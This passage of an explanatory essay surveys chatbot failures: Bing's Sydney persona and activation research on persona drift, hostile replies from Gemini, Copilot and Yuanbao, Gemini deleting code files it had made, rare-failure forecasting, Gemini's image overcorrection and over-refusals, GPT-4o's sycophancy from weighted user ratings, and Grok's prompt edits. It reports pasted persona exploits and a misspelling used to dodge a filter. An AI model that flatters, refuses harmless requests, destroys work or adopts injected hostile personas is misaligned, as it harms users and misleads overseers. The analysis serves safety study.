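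Roose's transcript shows this. When he asked what stressed it, the chatbot wrote that not much did, then that people who tried to trick it made it feel "sad and angry". By the time he mentioned the shadow self, the context already contained a character with feelings and grievances. The chatbot still answered that it was just a chat mode. It then suggested that its shadow self, if it had one, might be the part that wished to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated those two wishes and asked for an unfiltered version. The next reply included both in a long list of sentences that began "I want".

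Small pushes can add up over a conversation. Suppose the model weighs two possible speakers, the Assistant and a moody character, at odds of 99 to 1, and each new exchange is twice as likely if the moody character is speaking. After *n* exchanges the odds are 99 to 2ⁿ. The moody character's share is about 24% after five exchanges (99 to 32) and about 91% after ten (99 to 1,024). Clearing the context restores the odds to 99 to 1. Real models don't track odds this way, and some exchanges count for much more than others. A question about rakes, for instance, is strong evidence that the speaker should be a search assistant.

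### Measuring drift along the Assistant Axis

For three years such accounts rested mostly on transcripts. Then *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for persona drift inside three models whose parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

The team listed 275 characters, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each character and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A second model judged whether each answer was in character. While a model writes, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over a character's answers to get a single point for that character, and did the same for the model's ordinary, unprompted persona.

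They then looked for the direction along which these points differed most. In all three models, characters such as the bard, the trickster and the ghost were at one end, and characters such as the evaluator and the consultant were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultant's end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for all the other characters. A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model is to its default persona.

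The axis also affects behavior. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models dropped their identity more readily. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The same main directions already existed in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, as Marks and colleagues' persona selection account would predict.

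To study drift, the team had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing but drifted far from it in therapy and philosophy. This held for all three models, whichever AI played the user. The messages that caused the most drift were emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice, and demands that the model reflect on itself or describe its inner experience. Roose had spent much of his first hour making those last two demands.

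A reply's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written, which complicates the explanation that a chatbot's persona drifts because it builds on its own earlier replies. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. History still matters indirectly, because people write each message in response to the last reply, and few of them ask a search engine about its repressed desires in their first message.

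Drift away from the Assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play various characters, then made harmful requests, such as one about running a ransomware attack. The model complied more often when its first reply was farther from the Assistant, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon.

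Their proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on the model's position while it writes. If *h* is a layer's activations, *v* the axis and τ the floor, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* lies along the axis. Take *v* to have length 1 and τ to be 10. A position of 13 stays as it is, because the minimum is 0. A position of 4 gives a minimum of −6, and subtracting −6*v* moves the activations back up to 10. The team set the floor at about the average position of an ordinary Assistant reply and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

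With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. That figure comes from prompts that order the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, so more than a quarter would still work with it. The evidence on gradual drift is limited to a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned worried relatives. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously.

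The setup is limited because other AI models wrote the users' side of the conversations, and none of the three models studied was among the most capable of its time. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen in 31 languages and found that the English axis matched the others to varying degrees, from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means an identical direction. In each of the other 30 languages, the model's default state lay below the floor set by the English cap, so applying that cap would alter ordinary replies.

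### Persona vectors and attractor states

Lu and colleagues built on *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues used a written description of a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate, to find the matching direction in a model's activations. Developers can use these directions to monitor a trait, strengthen or weaken it, and detect when further training has shifted a model's character. The Assistant Axis shows that a model has left its default persona, while a trait vector can help show whether it is becoming more like the angel or the demon.

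Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where long conversations end up. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves or against a different model, and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When models debated their own copies, the debates of different models began in much the same place and then separated, and each model settled into its own region whatever the topic. The researchers call these regions attractor-like basins. For every model, the distance to the nearest other basin was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the points where its own debates ended. The pattern held when they removed the debating roles and when they repeated some of the runs.

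When two different models debated, they moved toward each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic report that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models drifted through philosophy and mutual gratitude into symbols with almost no words. No person was there to change the subject, but these conversations show that a model can tend to drift toward a particular kind of behavior. This could help explain why strangers in different countries described much the same Sydney.

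### Competing explanations of Sydney

None of these studies examined the model behind Bing Chat, whose parameters Microsoft and OpenAI did not release. The studies can make an explanation more or less plausible, but they can't confirm one.

Roose guessed that the model might be drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Thompson suspected that it had found a "home" in a type of person common on the internet, who is under-appreciated and constantly feels disrespected. He also quoted a pseudonymous Twitter user, janus, who suggested that such models fall into discrete "basins" of character and that Sydney was one of them. The later work best supports this kind of explanation. The directions that separate characters exist before post-training, models pushed away from the Assistant become theatrical, and different models settle into different basins. Nobody has traced Sydney to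 particular books or websites.

Another possibility is that Microsoft and OpenAI tuned the model too lightly before release. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant, but the models they studied had gone through normal post-training, so drift doesn't require unusually light tuning. Light tuning could still explain why Bing Chat drifted so easily when ChatGPT, public for ten weeks by then, had not become known for anything similar. Outsiders would need a record of how the companies tuned the two products to check this.

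Bing Chat's retrieval of news about itself explains some of Sydney's targets, but not its character. The chatbot could find von Hagen's post, and it told Roose that hackers had leaked its instructions. The Indian complaint, however, predates any such news if it is genuine, and Thompson's chatbot had information about von Hagen's post yet called him friendly. Thompson also noticed that a web search tended to bring back the ordinary Bing, perhaps because the dry text of the results became the most recent thing in the context.

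If the latest message matters more than the length of the chat, Microsoft probably did more to suppress Sydney by stopping Bing Chat from discussing itself than by limiting chats to five turns. The company made both changes at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

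## Rare hostile replies from mainstream assistants

Bing Chat's Sydney persona usually appeared after long or probing conversations. Over the next three years, people using mainstream assistants for homework, programming or shopping occasionally got equally alarming replies. The operators mostly described these as isolated malfunctions or blamed the user, but the cases seem to have at least four causes: a fault in the software that runs the model, a persona written by a user or employee, a loop of repeated text, and an unlikely sequence of words sampled by chance.

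### A software fault and two supplied characters

ChatGPT produced gibberish rather than abuse on 20 February 2024, but its failure has the clearest cause of these incidents. OpenAI reported that an update meant to improve the product had introduced a bug in the programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips. The bug depended on the hardware, not on the question. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* describes users posting screenshots of wild answers that evening. OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem seven minutes after its first public notice. Nobody outside the company checked those programs, but it is hard to find another explanation for a fault that appeared in many conversations on one evening and ended with a fix.

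Later that month, users of Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, shared a message objecting to "your new name, SupremacyAGI" and to a legal duty to worship it. Copilot had no such name, but it played the character the message described. It told one user that they were "legally required to answer my questions and worship me", according to *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*. TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it* quotes another reply threatening to send an "army of drones, robots, and cyborgs". Microsoft called the behavior "an exploit, not a feature". That explanation is convincing, because several users pasted in the same text and posted similar results.

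Microsoft gave much the same explanation for two other exchanges from that month, but it is less convincing there. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who claimed to have PTSD and asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologized, did it three more times and wrote, "I don't care if you live or die." The later replies may have followed from the first, since a transcript in which a speaker apologizes for hurting someone and then does it again reads like a scene with a cruel character. In the other exchange, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then that maybe he didn't, and ended with a devil emoji.

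Microsoft said that users had "intentionally crafted" such prompts to get around its safety systems. Fraser denied using any trick, and Microsoft published no evidence that he had. Even if he was only testing Copilot, a person in real distress could type the same question.

A chatbot's strange replies can also be written by an employee. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its phone assistant, Olive, talked about its family. After one caller gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year, according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Another person wrote that Olive had talked about its mother's "angry voice" and claimed to be a real person. Woolworths said a team member had written replies about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and it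 removed them.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1393* (2026) instead links the stories to an upgrade based on Google's Gemini, but Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) reports that the upgrade had not yet launched. Mediaweek also quotes a line describing Olive's uncle as "one of the 1st ever fuel cells", which reads like a joke that a person wrote. Woolworths' account is more plausible, although it doesn't address Olive's claim to be a real person. Olive's stories weren't hostile, and they weren't rare either, because a script runs every time a customer triggers it.

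### Gemini's loop

In August 2025 a Reddit user posted Gemini's attempts to fix a coding bug. After repeated failures, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) mentions a similar screenshot from June, in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix.

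A feedback loop can explain the 86 repetitions. Each copy of a sentence in the context makes another copy more likely, until the model gives almost no probability to anything else. If the chance of another copy had been 50% each time, the chance of 85 more copies would have been about 3 in 10²⁶. At 99%, it would have been about 43%. Repetition on this scale therefore comes from a model giving nearly all the probability to another copy, rather than from unlucky sampling.

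The loop doesn't explain why the repeated sentence was self-abuse and not, say, a line of code. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) suggests an answer. It tested several models, including Google's downloadable Gemma models, by rejecting their answers over several turns and scoring the replies for frustration. In one version, the user asked something as simple as the capital of France and neutrally rejected the answer twice. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model reached a high score in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model from outside Google. The Gemma model's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

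Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into self-deprecating spirals, but it didn't become incoherent as Gemma did. A long debugging session also involves repeated rejection, so Kilpatrick's "looping bug" probably describes only part of the problem. The scores measure the text and are not evidence that the models feel anything.

### Replies with no clear trigger

On 13 November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Gemini for homework about older adults. He asked about the difficulty of earning an income after retirement and finally asked it to verify a fact, according to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024). Gemini answered with a passage that began "This is for you, human", called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had taken action to prevent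 similar ones (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*).

"Non-sensical" describes ChatGPT's gibberish better than this reply, in which every sentence was clear and aimed at the reader. The student's sister said it could have put someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge". In a second statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google called the incident isolated and said it was preventing the conversation from being shared further or continued while it investigated, but it named no cause. The reply is well verified, since Google acknowledged it and TweakTown's *Google AI chatbot frightens student* linked to the full transcript. But closing the conversation to protect users also made it harder for outsiders to look for an explanation.

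In early January 2026, Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, insulted a user who had asked it to change a website's code. Yuanbao has tens of millions of daily users. Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, translates the reply as "Why are you so annoying?", followed by a complaint about wasted time and an order to get lost. The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026) reported that this happened twice within two hours and that the user shared screenshots and a screen recording. TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) reported that several users had posted such recordings.

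Some people online suspected that an employee had typed the insults. Tencent said its logs ruled this out, confirmed that the user had done nothing to provoke them, and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". An analyst whom Li cites guessed that the model had picked up abuse from programmers' notes in its training data, but nobody has verified this.

In February a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image and revised his request several times. Yuanbao returned an image with an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. This time Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

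An unlikely draw in the random sampling of words is the best explanation for Gemini's "please die" and Yuanbao's insults, but only because the other explanations fit badly. A few improbable words are enough to turn a reply hostile. If a reply happens to open with "This is for you, human", threats become a likely continuation, because few texts that begin that way go on to give an ordinary answer.

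### The arithmetic of rare replies

An assistant that writes *N* replies a day, each with probability *p* of being hostile, will send *N* × *p* hostile replies a day on average. If *N* is a billion and *p* is one in ten million, that is 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. These values of *N* and *p* are illustrative, since Tencent and Google gave no rate with their explanations, though Google has published one for its search answers.

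One user sees something very different. A person who reads 20 replies a day reads 7,300 a year, and the probability of meeting at least one hostile reply is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07%

or about one in 1,400. Nearly everyone could use the assistant for years without trouble. Yet if only one recipient in 10,000 posted a screenshot, the public would still see three or four a year.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make a similar calculation for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They correctly find an average of one harmful output a day. But they also equate this with the probability of at least one, which is only about 63% because some days have two or three and others have none.

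The calculation also assigns every reply the same risk, which the Yuanbao case suggests is wrong. If insults fell at random on one reply in ten million, a user who had just received one and asked for 50 more replies would have had a five-in-a-million chance of another. Something in that user's context, perhaps the first insult itself, probably made insults far more likely. An average of one in ten million can also arise if one reply in a million comes from an unusual context where a tenth of replies are hostile. Most users would then face almost no risk, while a few would face a high one.

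### Why tests miss them

If one reply in ten million is hostile, a developer who reads a million test replies has a 90% chance of seeing no hostile ones. The developer needs about 30 million replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software has to check that many, and if it wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, it will raise 30,000 false alarms along with about three true ones.

Testing a model with only one reply per question can also miss harmful replies. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned models, without using tricks to get around their refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders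 of magnitude, so testing one wording is a poor guide to what users will see.

Test questions also differ from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to tell the two apart. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every standard kind of test as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Few testers would think to look for replies wishing the user dead by asking a chatbot to check a fact about retirement income.

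### Forecasting from small samples

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often a rare reply will occur without waiting for it to happen. A model that gives a safe answer still assigns some probability to an unsafe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow as the set of queries gets larger. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, they find that −ln *Q*(*n*) falls by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

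For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has about a 0.03% chance of failing (−ln *Q* = 8) and the worst in 1,000 has about a 2% chance (−ln *Q* = 4). If −ln *Q* keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the chance will be about 14% for the worst in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries that nearly always gave safe answers would then imply that a deployment handling 100,000 will include a query that fails more than a third of the time.

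Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemistry, were within a factor of ten of the true value. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set, and they assumed users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. They did not study spontaneous insults.

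Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. They steer the model's activations toward harmful output, much as Lu and colleagues pushed models along the Assistant Axis, and draw *k* replies from the steered version. The estimate is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) · *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the real and steered models give to reply *xᵢ*. If 100 of 1,000 steered replies are harmful and the real model would write each of them 10,000 times less often, the estimated rate is one in 100,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

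In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by altering the model's parameters instead of its activations. For their simplest kind of event, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But they tested only small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and chose events whose true probability they could calculate or measure independently. They also warn that the altered model may miss some of the ways the real one fails, which can make the estimate far too low. Both importance-sampling methods start from a given prompt, so a developer would still need to know which conversations to examine.

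Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave by removing the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations, having the model write a new one, and counting the misbehavior. They compared these forecasts with what happened after launch for several releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

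The method is much less useful for a reply like "please die". Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic. They acknowledge that a failure 300 times rarer, occurring once in ten million conversations, would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. Their largest error was for a known fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors arose because the test software differed from the software that served the public. A test on different software could also have missed the ChatGPT gibberish, which came from chip configurations rather than anything the model had learned.

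## Tuning that went too far: Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery

Yuanbao's insults were too rare for ordinary testing to catch, but the faults that embarrassed Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025 were common. Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, and an updated ChatGPT praised its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Both faults came from deliberate changes. Google wanted its images to show a wider range of people, and OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to learn more from its users' reactions, but each change also affected requests where it did harm.

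### The bias Google set out to correct

An image generator learns from pictures and captions, mostly collected from the web, and tends to draw whatever most often goes with a word. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022, drew white men 97% of the time when given prompts such as "CEO" or "director". The Washington Post (2024) found a stereotype about poverty in another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, which drew only non-white people when asked for someone receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white.

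A developer can try to fix this by changing the training data or tuning the model, but applying a rule to each request takes less work. In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to prompts without showing users the change, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). This is a form of prompt rewriting, in which a language model typically expands the user's short request into a detailed description for the image generator to draw from.

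In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3, a later version, in March and April 2024. It rewrote the prompt "generate a banana" as several lines about a ripe banana on a white background. It rewrote "a group of rich people" as "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some range of skin tones. Without the words "a group of", the description no longer mentioned diversity. For "a successful person", all 20 images showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, though the descriptions did not specify race, sex or age. The rewriting hid the image generator's bias for some wordings but not for others.

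### What Gemini drew and refused to draw

Gemini began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, using the image model Imagen 2. About three weeks later, a user on X posted Gemini's pictures of a "1943 German Solidier", which showed Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the user misspelled "soldier" on purpose to get past a filter that blocked Nazi images.

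The Washington Post described a straightforward request for a portrait of an American Founding Father that produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Gemini also often refused to draw white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* cited Stratechery's observation that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for white men.

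The problem affected only some requests. Shortly before Google paused all images of people on 22 February, a reporter for The Washington Post asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several others, and Gemini drew white people. The newspaper also defended some of the mocked images. Gemini had drawn a Black pope, for example, and several of the cardinals then considered likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black, but the German soldiers are much harder to defend.

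### Google's two causes

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first cause was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". Someone who asks for football players may want variety, he wrote, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

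Suppose a rule adds one of five ethnicities at random to each image, and only one of the five is white. For a request such as "a person walking a dog", four images will usually show a mixture. For a German soldier of 1943, the chance that all four images show a white soldier is (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that none does is (4/5)⁴, or 41%. The rule treats both requests the same way because it doesn't check whether variety suits them.

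Ars Technica suggested leaving out the diversity terms when a prompt involves a historical subject. That would fix the images of soldiers but not those of present-day scenes. Baum and Villasenor point out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik or Tokyo should also reflect who lives there.

The other cause Raghavan gave was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun to treat harmless prompts as sensitive. A rule that only adds ethnic terms to prompts would not by itself cause this over-refusal. When harmful requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct refusals, as in the search for rare hostile replies. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, about 95% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Raghavan said that the caution had grown "over time" but did not say what had changed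 in a feature that was three weeks old.

### What outsiders inferred

Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean further training of the model or changes to the instructions around it, and his post does not mention prompt rewriting. Google Cloud's documentation describes a tool that uses a language model to rewrite prompts for Imagen on Vertex AI, a Google service for developers. The documentation shows that Google had such a tool, but not that the Gemini app used it to add ethnic terms.

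Platformer treated prompt rewriting as the established cause. Ars Technica was more careful, writing that Gemini "seems to do something similar" to OpenAI's technique. Part of its evidence was an X user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process, but a chatbot can invent such a description. Users also reported that when they asked for a person holding "a sign that says", the hidden words sometimes appeared on the sign. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's description of itself.

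Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, or generating more images than it displayed and ranking those with darker skin first. The second mechanism explains the soldiers poorly, because ranking can only promote images that the generator has already drawn. Adding terms to prompts fits both the images and OpenAI's precedent, but it remains an inference.

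Mitchell objected to both techniques because they correct a system after training, and argued that developers should curate their data well from the start. In an essay for Time, she wrote that Google had foreseen the risk of showing too many white people but had apparently not worked through other foreseeable uses, such as historical pictures. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, which Google's staff probably hadn't been given the resources to do in time. Better data would help with Baum and Villasenor's 20 successful young men, but the developer would still have to decide what an open-ended request should show.

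### A pause of weeks that lasted six months

*Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) includes the memo that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent to staff on 27 February. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the image feature had passed several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results.

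Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*. He said that Gemini was already at least 80% better on "the test cases that we've covered", but that is little evidence of how it would handle the kind of cases nobody had thought of, which had caused the failure.

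Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within a few weeks, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024). It returned in late August with a newer model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and done more red-teaming. It announced an early version for paying users, starting in English. Gemini still would not generate images of minors or photorealistic images of identifiable people. In October, PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported that free users still couldn't generate images of people. They gained access later, according to 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

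### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about extravagant praise. One forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quoted a reply that called the reader "divine and chosen". Nobody has verified that quotation, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

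By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The fault arose during reinforcement learning, a part of tuning in which OpenAI scores the model's replies by combining several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

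A made-up example illustrates the weakening. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter. The primary signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight and user ratings the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. This happens whenever the primary signal's share is below 62.5%, even though that signal still gives the honest reply a higher score. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

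User ratings help correct real faults, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate one reply at a time, and agreement that pleases them today can hurt them later. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it named the ratings as only one possible cause and added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

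### What the tests measured

OpenAI had tested the update much more systematically than Google appears to have tested Gemini's images. The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. But such tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users reward flattery, a model that flatters more will do well in both training and testing.

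The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm caused by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a chatbot that encouraged an ordinary user's bad idea. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the launch process. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favorable metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

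Google mainly failed to test enough kinds of prompts, since a short list of historical ones would have exposed the problem. OpenAI's testers had noticed something was off, but the company gave their judgment too little weight. In response, it said it would treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates. Google's published promises were more general.

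A useful test of either correction needs cases where the behavior is wanted and cases where it isn't. Gemini should vary people's ethnicity when asked for images of a person walking a dog, but not when asked for a German soldier in 1943. A chatbot should disagree with a customer who is wrong about the returns policy and agree with one who is right. If the test includes only customers who are wrong, a model that contradicts everyone will get a perfect score.

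### Signs of improvement

It is hard to judge from the companies' accounts how much either fault has declined. Brin's 80% covers only test cases that Google chose. Google also said that images of people had improved with Imagen 3, but it published no rate of mistaken refusals. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the rollback. User approval can't substitute for that rate, because the faulty GPT-4o update did well on approval.

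OpenAI has since developed a better way to test for flattery. In the method that Williams and colleagues described in 2026, a new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations. This can measure a common fault like flattery before release, but it is much less suited to rare insults. The method still needs a grader that can tell deserved praise from flattery. Measuring over-refusal is similarly difficult, because software can easily count refusals but someone has to decide which requests were harmless.

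OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, and Platformer suggested that chatbots could similarly adapt their images to each user. Personalization would help where the answer depends on taste, such as who should appear in a picture of dog walkers. It would not make an image of a German soldier from 1943 historically accurate, and users who prefer flattery could choose the most flattering personality.

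## Operator instructions and the surrounding feed: Grok's posts in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI blamed the instructions given to its chatbot Grok for three scandals in 2025. It said that in February and May an employee had changed Grok's system prompt without permission. In July, Grok spent part of a day praising Hitler, which xAI said happened because retired instructions had come back into use by mistake.

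### A chatbot that replies in public

Most chatbots answer one person in private, but Grok replies publicly on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which xAI bought in 2025. Anyone can type "@grok" under a post, and Grok responds in the same thread. The context for that reply contains xAI's instructions, posts from the thread, and any other posts or web pages the software fetches, so strangers write much of it.

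*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies, posted from 7 March 2025, when X introduced the feature, to 28 May. Four fifths of the requests came in existing threads. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and two assistants labeled 500 by hand as a check. About 37% of all requests asked for information and another 18% asked Grok to verify a claim, often with a question as short as "Is this true?" Politics was the most common topic, and only 0.4% of requests were harassment. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes.

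Users were therefore mostly treating Grok as a reference work, and it was a passable one. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. But an operator can change a chatbot's answers for all users at once by editing one sentence of its prompt.

Musk often intervened publicly in Grok's answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it became "low fertility rates", one of Musk's own concerns, according to WUSF (2025).

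### February: a line about sources

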